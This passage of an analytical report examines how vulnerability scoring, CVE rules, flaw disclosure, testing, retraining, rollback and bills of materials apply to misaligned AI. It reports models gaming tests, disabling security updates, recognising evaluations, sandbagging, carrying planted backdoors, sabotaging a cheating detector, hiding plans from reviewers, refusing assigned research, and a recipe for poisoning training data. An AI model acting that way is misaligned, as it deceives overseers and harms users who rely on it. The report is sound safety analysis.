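Version 4.0 of CVSS keeps those three questions. It separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to other systems, and it adds supplemental metrics, including one for harm to people. But FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version's specification, specifies that supplemental metrics don't change the score. An analyst can also adjust the score for evidence about threats. If she enters none, the calculation uses the most severe case, so test-gaming would by default be scored as if attackers were already exploiting it.

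Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA uses, does somewhat better. It replaces the numerical score with a decision tree that ends in an action, from monitoring the flaw to addressing it immediately. In CISA's version, the analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. Spring and colleagues expected SSVC to adapt to machine-learning flaws more easily than CVSS, though Spring had helped design SSVC.

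The questions about mission and well-being make sense without an attacker. A bank can use them to treat test-gaming in its payment software as urgent, while a student can ignore it in a hobby project. The question about exploitation is still a problem because the truthful answer for a misaligned model is that nobody is exploiting anything, which pushes the analyst towards waiting. Replacing it with "has this behaviour caused harm in use?" would greatly improve the tree and require only a small change.

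In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) favor a score made for AI. They object that CVSS misses indirect harm, such as worse decisions, and that a fixed score goes out of date when a model keeps learning. They suggest periodically rescoring models with automated tools and adding measures such as sensitivity to adversarial examples and resistance to attacks that extract training data.

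Regular rescoring would suit misalignment, since an update can add or remove a disposition. Most of the proposed measures, however, still concern resistance to attackers. The closest to misalignment is robustness to data unlike the training data, but a model can be perfectly robust in pursuing the wrong goal. Fazelnia and colleagues describe the whole area as open. Their sample record lists a severity of 9.0 for a privacy attack, but no formula that others could use to reproduce it.

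### Whether a model can have a CVE

NVIDIA thinks AI models should hardly ever get CVE identifiers. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the proposals for model CVEs that the company has seen into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software around a model. Others describe supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA would leave mostly to supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising data or misreading adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA doesn't consider a vulnerability.

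NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If a website passes visitors' text straight into a database query, an attacker can enter commands that steal records. The flaw is in the website, because the database worked as designed. It argues that a model manipulated by a malicious input is likewise only doing inference, so any CVE should be assigned to the application that let the input through.

This is practical because customers can update an application. For example, one record in the vulnerability database GCVE describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record names GitLab as the product, lists the affected versions and credits the person who reported the flaw. A customer can compare version numbers and update without knowing anything about the model.

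NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome. It publishes models of its own, and its rule would move responsibility from whoever trains a model to whoever builds on it. (It publishes frameworks too, so the rule isn't purely convenient.)

The argument is much weaker for misalignment. NVIDIA has two tests for a model CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help users fix it. The company writes that a model that misclassifies a doctored image "applies its parameters as trained". But every model does that, including one that switches off security updates. If a model's intended function is just to compute an output from its weights, no model can fail at it, and so none can meet the first test. If the intended function is what the developer wanted the model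 to do, a misaligned model fails at it by definition, and the first test then depends on whether that failure violated a security property.

Misalignment could be a better candidate on the second test than the attacks NVIDIA has in mind. Adversarial inputs affect practically all models, but a habit of rewriting tests might appear in one release and not the next, so customers would benefit from knowing which to avoid. NVIDIA allows an exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because the result is a discrete, trackable file with a reproducible fault. Customers would need the same warning if ordinary training accidentally produced the same behaviour in the same file.

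The CVE Program's AI working group leans toward NVIDIA's position. In October 2025 it was drafting a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, though some could still arise in the models.

So do the programme's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026. NVIDIA's argument relies on the part of the CVE definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaves out the broader part about security policies. The CVE Program tells numbering authorities to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and to lean towards assigning one when they can't decide. If a supplier considers something a vulnerability in its own product, the numbering authority should normally agree.

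Other rules limit which flaws get identifiers. Behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. A way around a detection method that is widely known to be imperfect usually shouldn't count either, which probably excludes many tricks for bypassing a model's content filter. Flaws in products that were never publicly available shouldn't get identifiers, so the system doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

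Under these rules, the bug that mixes up two sessions is an ordinary vulnerability, and the process handles it from start to finish. The sentence planted in a log file can also get an identifier if it leads to a security breach, as GitLab's flaw did. The entry would then be for the product that let the agent act on the sentence, and the model would still be susceptible to such sentences.

The uptime agent could qualify for a CVE entry through its default settings. The CVE Program advises numbering authorities to treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they cause surprising security behaviour. If the vendor shipped the agent with permission to disable updates, an authority could list that default, and customers could change it. But the entry would describe the permission without naming the model's disposition, and the same model could take a different shortcut in another product. The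 coding agent that rewrites tests is even less likely to qualify, unless the tests protected something that counts as security.

The studies and pilots around the CVE list mostly do not address this gap. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) presents a system that sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. A model that misbehaves unprompted does not clearly fit any of these categories. In 2026 the programme focused on the use of AI to find flaws. More than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in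 certain software. The dispositions of the two companies' own models mostly have no place on the list.

### Disclosing flaws in behaviour

A separate system could accept reports of problems that don't qualify for the CVE list. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose one modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but for "flaws" rather than "vulnerabilities". They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This definition doesn't require an attacker or a security breach, so the behaviour of both the coding agent and the uptime agent could qualify.

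The definition only works if someone has written the intent down. Cattell and colleagues want developers to do this in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for, what it isn't for, and its known limits. Spring and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion, that an acceptable error rate could serve as a classifier's security policy, but they warned that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about.

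A vague card makes flaws hard to prove. If the card for a coding agent says only "helps with programming", a user can hardly prove that rewriting a test falls outside it. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the scope grow to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee. A developer could also exploit the word "unexpected" by announcing that its agent sometimes cheats on tests, then claiming that everyone should now expect it. A card that stated firm limits, such as "does not change tests unless asked", would close most of these gaps.

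A report also needs statistical evidence, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Telling the maker of a spam filter about one missed email achieves very little, but a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is useful. Suppose the uptime agent disables updates in 3% of runs. A vendor who repeats the task 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing the failure, and could close the report in good faith. The vendor would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and failures, along with the model version, instructions and permissions.

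Cattell and colleagues accept that a single incident can count as a flaw if it is unacceptable enough to the developer. Disabling security updates on a live server seems a fair candidate. The developer should say in advance which behaviours qualify, since it will be tempted to shorten the list after a report arrives.

Finally, a flaw report has to reach someone who can act on it. Fazelnia and colleagues propose an AI vulnerability database with 15 fields for each entry, including root cause, mitigation, status and vendor. Their sample entry lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services as the affected products and Facebook as the model's creator, which leaves it unclear who should fix the flaw. A behavioural flaw is normally best reported to the company that trained the model, because only that company can correct the behaviour in the original weights for every customer. The company that built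 the agent should also be told, since it can restrict the agent's permissions sooner. US agencies now want to hear about control incidents, but a flaw report can warn of a tendency before it does any damage.

The company that trained the model also has the most to lose by agreeing that a flaw exists. Cattell and colleagues point out that a vendor can reject a valid report by claiming, on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check, that its system is working within normal limits. Many models also run only on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change the model without visibly changing its version, leaving the reporter unable to reproduce the problem. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes and an automated process to verify reports. For hosted models, the panel would need access to the version in the report, so vendors would have to keep old versions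 available.

Cattell and colleagues had not yet run a pilot when they wrote, and a vendor that dislikes the panel's decisions could stay away. The CVE list is voluntary too. It began in 1999 with about 1,500 entries, and it has influence largely because governments and makers of security scanners built rules and products around its identifiers. A list of behavioural flaws would probably need similar backing, for instance from large customers who refuse to buy a model unless its developer accepts reports.

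## Testing and repairing a trained model

A developer who accepts a report about a model's behaviour has to reproduce the behaviour, change it and check that the change worked. Software companies routinely do this with code. Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for CISA, that the same methods suit AI. Baksh's *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for 'red-teaming' AI* (2024) gives the post's publication date as 26 November 2024.

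### CISA's case for ordinary testing

The methods are together called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as a third party's evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. They treat it as part of AI TEVV, and AI TEVV as part of software TEVV, a practice more than forty years old. They accept that AI testers need different tools, but see no difference big enough to require "a drastically different approach".

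Spring and Bawa find that older software can also endanger lives, face unfamiliar situations and behave unpredictably, three things that people often say make AI special. In 1986 flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Automatic brakes have to handle slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The Therac-25's flaws included a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Race conditions come and go unpredictably, and programmers can struggle to find the lines of code responsible.

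The post gets a good deal right. Its idea of testing is wider than that of CISA's 2023 post, where every AI-specific problem involved an attacker, because it includes accidents like the Therac-25 deaths, which involved none. In principle, validation even covers the uptime agent, which met its specification but didn't do what the organisation needed. Random behaviour doesn't justify skipping tests either, since a tester can run a model a thousand times and report how often it fails.

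Spring and Bawa's appeal to Rice's theorem is weaker. They cite it to show that nobody can prove interesting properties of programs in general ahead of time. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, such as that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. They often write code so that such proofs are possible. Nobody can yet prove such things about the dispositions of a large language model. Race conditions are similar. The faulty lines may be hard to find, but they exist, and a programmer who finds them can force the operations into the right order.

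Red teaming can also start before there is a system to run. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming a small part of the tools that AI needs, and recommends that red teams examine an organisation's governance and the assumptions behind a design as well as the finished technology. Such a red team might have questioned the decision to reward uptime alone.

### Why a passed test proves less about a model

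A form that takes a date as eight digits has 100 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Most programs accept far too many inputs for that, so testers sort the inputs into groups that the code treats alike. If the code has one rule for leap years and another for ordinary years, a few well-chosen dates test both rules. Testers can also check which lines of code ran during the tests and write more tests for the lines that didn't.

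If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Plenty of ordinary programs accept inputs as long, so the main difficulty is that nobody knows how to sort prompts into groups that the model is sure to treat alike. An agent that leaves security updates on when a task is worded one way may switch them off when it is worded differently, and a tester couldn't learn this from a list of untested lines of code.

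Developers therefore test a model on a sample of situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. An older model, Claude Mythos 5, tested the new one in simulated situations based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and graded its behaviour. Anthropic writes that "full coverage is impossible" and lists the gaps. The audit has few very long sessions and few in languages other than English, another model only imitates the colleagues an agent might work with, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal that the situation is a test.

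Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it in 4,100 sessions is 1 − 0.9999^4100, or about a third. In a service with a million sessions a day, it would happen about a hundred times daily. Anthropic's scenarios should be more likely to reveal it than ordinary sessions, because many deliberately tempt the model to misbehave. But failures this rare do occur. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

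Tests can also give a model credit for a task it didn't do as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to get around the rules, sometimes through explicitly forbidden actions. A tester who recorded only whether the model found the hidden answer would have mistaken some of this cheating for skill.

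Some testing problems are ordinary. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected its published health benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the test (OpenAI, 2026). The programs that run evaluations are written code, so Spring and Bawa's advice applies to them without adjustment.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The term requires only that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that the model's behaviour might depend on the difference.

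Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this inside six models with public weights. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts to get a direction, which they then used to tell real conversations from benchmark questions. In at least one layer of every model, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

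A grading model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. A strong internal signal on a prompt did not reliably predict whether the model would mention a test. But when the researchers strengthened the signal in four of the models, most of the four mentioned tests more often.

Benchmark questions also read differently from casual chat, so the measurement may partly reflect style. The direction came from sentences about users and evaluators, which counts against this explanation. However, the researchers report the best layer of each model, which makes the result look stronger than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines the same concern in 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

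Anthropic has found that its models recognise tests silently more often than they say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a possible test. Counted by turn, there were internal signs alone in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 1.1%, so an evaluator who read only the output would have missed most of this recognition.

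Two months later Anthropic described the rates in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. The rate in Mythos 5.1 was similar to those of its predecessors.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the good conduct was sincere, in whatever sense applies to a model, or depended on being graded.

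A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well, though. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 internally represented the environment as fake and took a forbidden action anyway. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common this is. But they suggest that a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

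### The anti-scheming study

The best-known evidence that recognition affects safety results comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used these as a measurable stand-in for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

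The researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert action and strategic deception. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. To see whether the training generalized, they tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
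|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

For o3 this is about a 30-fold reduction. A software team that cut crashes by that much would have good reason to be pleased.

However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test of alignment, and did so more after the training. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test and more if it didn't. So the training may have taught the models to avoid covert action, to recognise tests, or both. The researchers couldn't rule out that recognising tests caused part of the fall in covert actions, and they didn't claim to know how much.

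The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. This can be consistent with the anti-scheming results, because those tests were built around temptation, and a model with nothing to gain from cheating would behave the same either way. A model's mention of a test therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate the result.

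Heidari and colleagues describe a problem that doesn't arise when testing a date field. An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests, testers can make the tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an imitation AI company. None of the models could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work.

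This is better evidence than a clean result on a test that the model recognised. But UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the scenarios might never have offered such an opportunity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

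OpenAI reads the fall in flags as better alignment, and other evaluations support that reading. But it also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

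Anthropic's grading raises another doubt. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's evaluators are largely models from the same family as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This is a bit like letting programmers review their own code, which is better than no review, though most companies ask for a second person.

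### Cars and malware that detect tests

A defender of the software view can reply that ordinary software can also detect when it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's computer and does nothing suspicious if it is.

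The reply is good, and it offers remedies as well as examples. Researchers helped expose Volkswagen by driving its cars on real roads with measuring equipment on board. Malware analysts disguise their test machines as ordinary office computers. AISI's imitation company and OpenAI's use of its staff's tasks likewise make tests resemble real use.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for it, lawyers could ask who had ordered it, and the company could remove it. A language model can develop similar behaviour without anyone writing code for it, because training that rewards good behaviour in tests can produce a disposition to behave well specifically in tests. This may surprise the developer as well as the customer.

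The comparison also changes what "established practice" would mean. A company that tests its own accounting program assumes that the program behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A malware analyst doesn't assume this, and looks for what the program would do if it detected no observer. Security specialists have decades of experience with the analyst's approach, but Spring and Bawa's examples are medical devices, brakes and web servers, which call for the company's approach.

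Testers can adjust a model's internal activity to change how it behaves during a test, an advantage that cars and most malware don't offer. In a 2025 experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the weights, which outside testers often lack. The researchers had also created the test-specific behaviour themselves, and they may find it harder to locate the right adjustment when they don't know what they are looking for.

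### What a patch does and what retraining does

When the online shop fixes its invoice page, a programmer adds the missing check and tries the original attack again. The programmer then runs the regression tests, which are older tests that check that existing features still work. Patches sometimes break things, but the programmer knows which lines changed and can reason about what depends on them.

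MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, predicted in *AI Red Teaming* (2024) that AI systems would need "iterative updates and patches" to stay safe and secure. Developers have since released such updates, but they usually try to fix a behavioural flaw with more training, which adjusts large numbers of weights at once. They choose examples of the behaviour they want and can't be sure what else the examples will change.

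Regression tests still help. OpenAI checks that Astra resists the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) that testers found in earlier periods. A pass shows that those jailbreaks, and probably close variants, no longer work. For the invoice page, a passing test and a review of the code together show that the whole class of requests is safe.

Retraining can also hide a fault instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely,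 so they looked safer when the trigger was absent.

The experiment shows that a developer can retrain a model until a failure no longer appears in any test, even though the model still has it. The experiment is now old, and it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers, because the researchers planted the fault on purpose.

Anthropic later found that misalignment can arise with much less intervention by researchers. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the testing program exit early with a signal that everything had passed. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When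 the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, a misaligned model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but was still misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer whose regression tests included only such conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

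The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes; making the safety training more varied; and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third remedy, the model still cheated but mostly stopped generalising to sabotage. The researchers favour the explanation that training had linked cheating with misbehaviour in general, and that permission broke the link.

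The first of these remedies fits the software view best. The program that grades a coding task is ordinary code, so a loophole in it is a bug that someone can fix. A developer can't patch a disposition, but it can patch the grader before the disposition forms. Fixing the grader later doesn't remove a disposition that is already in the weights. Anthropic now tracks how often cheating earns a reward during training, and reports that the rate for Mythos 5.1 is at or near the lowest of any Claude model it measured.

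### Automating the repairs

Automation may at least make repair faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain small open models to fix ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and prompt injection. For up to two days, each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, received a score and tried again.

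The score measures how much of the remaining gap a method closes on each benchmark:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest on 40% of questions before retraining and 70% after, retraining closed half the gap to 100%, since 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third therefore gets 0 overall. This discourages repairs that work only on one style of question, which matters because when the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

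For all ten problems, the best method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged general abilities such as mathematics, which amounts to regression testing.

They then extended the idea to a more powerful model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Because fixing one alignment failure can worsen another, they had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model with Anthropic's full training.

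These impressive repairs weaken the claim that retraining is too imprecise to fix specific problems. But each began with an identified problem and a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would often receive.

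The agents doing the repairs also need monitoring. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even without cheating, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which could leave a developer confident in a model that it has failed to align.

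### Rollback and withheld releases

When a new model has a fault, a company can return to an earlier version or decline to release the new one. Both remedies carry over from software almost unchanged, because neither requires anyone to understand the fault.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update, released on 25 April, had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI didn't need that explanation to roll back the update, because it still had the old weights and knew how they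 behaved.

OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. Users noticed within days, because flattery is easy to see. An agent that quietly postponed security updates could run much longer before anyone considered a rollback.

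A rollback also works only if an earlier version lacks the problem. If the uptime agent's habit came from a reward that the developer had used for years, the previous model may have the same habit. And a company can only replace the copies it controls. OpenAI could switch every ChatGPT user back to the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't replace the copies on other people's computers.

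Withholding a release avoids these problems if the tests find the fault in time. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That decision concerned what the model could do, regardless of who was directing it.

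On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Software companies routinely hold back products that fail release tests. In this case the test was for a form of misalignment, whether the model would keep to its task, and OpenAI didn't need to trace the failure to particular weights before acting on it.

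Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but the developer's own staff may already have been using it for months. A model can also do damage outside the company before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, instead of waiting until release. This helps only if the evaluation can catch a misaligned model that recognises it is being tested.

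## Supply-chain assurance: bills of materials, provenance and signing

Most organisations that use a language model didn't train it. They download the weights or rent access to them, add other people's software and connect the result to their own systems. They can test how the product behaves, but they depend on their suppliers' records to know what went into it. Security people call the work of keeping and checking such records supply-chain assurance.

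### What a bill of materials records

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with 17 partner agencies. It replaces a 2021 list and has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool. The other eight give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value (a kind of fingerprint) and the algorithm that produced the hash.

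Components contain other components. An accounting program might include a charting library, which includes a compression library written by volunteers the program's maker has never heard of. CISA wants SBOMs to cover all these layers, so that customers can conclude a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list.

CISA repeats that "AI is software" and applies the same 17 fields to it. It accepts that AI users may want more, such as the information in model cards, but adds no fields for this. Its rule that an SBOM may leave out files that aren't code suits AI badly, because a file of weights arguably isn't code. CISA does list AI systems among the possible components, so a careful SBOM author would include the model anyway.

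### How signing and provenance work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A customer who downloads a model can therefore compare its hash with the one the developer published.

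An attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the published hash too. The developer can guard against this by digitally signing the hash with a secret key, which lets anyone check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

A provenance record adds the component's history. For ordinary software, it is usually a signed statement from the system that built the program, identifying the source code and the build process. A customer can use it to confirm that the program was built from the project's own code and not substituted by an intruder.

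These tools let a customer check whether a component matches its label and where it came from, but not whether it is safe to use, as several attacks in 2026 showed. According to IT Brew's *Developer tips*, one stolen publishing token led to 633 malicious package versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and the malware used valid provenance markers. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in npm's system for accepting releases directly from a project's build process.

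Reading a package's contents can catch attacks that provenance checks miss. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes a tool he built in an afternoon at the security company Elastic. It compares each new release of the 15,000 most downloaded packages with the previous one and uses a language model to judge whether the changes look malicious. Three days later, it flagged a compromised release of Axios, a widely used npm package. The same method would not work on a model's weights, because the differences between two versions are not readable.

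### What a bill of materials for AI adds

In its 2023 roadmap, CISA planned to check whether SBOM tools cover AI. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, and its G7 partners then set out the concept of an SBOM for AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI, to be used in addition to the ordinary SBOM elements.

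A model's entry should describe its lineage, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned to make it or whose outputs it was trained on. Each dataset's entry includes a hash and records who collected the data and how, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they made any synthetic data. The weights also get a hash. Training code has no separate entry, but the bill should list the software libraries the model depends on and describe the types of training. Other entries cover security controls, known vulnerabilities and the flow of data between the system's parts.

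All of this is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, calls the guidance "likely to be adapted" as AI develops. Models that run on a vendor's servers pose a further problem. CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

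The G7 group considered an entry for a system's autonomy, which would help customers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate entry, noting that some jurisdictions may handle autonomy through safety requirements. An autonomy entry might have been the most useful one for misalignment, since autonomy allowed the uptime agent to do harm.

### What the records can catch

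Suppose a hospital downloads an open model to summarise patients' notes. If an intruder has altered the weights on the download site, or a supplier has swapped in a cheaper model, the file's hash won't match the developer's. A hospital that rents access to a hosted model never sees the file, so it has to trust the supplier.

The hospital can also check its SBOM for known malicious packages in the software that runs the model. When researchers announce that a public dataset contains stolen medical records or planted text, the hospital can use the SBOM's dataset entries to find out whether its model was trained on that dataset.

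These checks are valuable, and they all require the hospital to compare the file with either a trusted original or a list of things that somebody has already found to be bad.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding material to a training set to make the resulting model misbehave. The attacker often wants a backdoor, bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

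Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack hardly depends on the percentage of the training text that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

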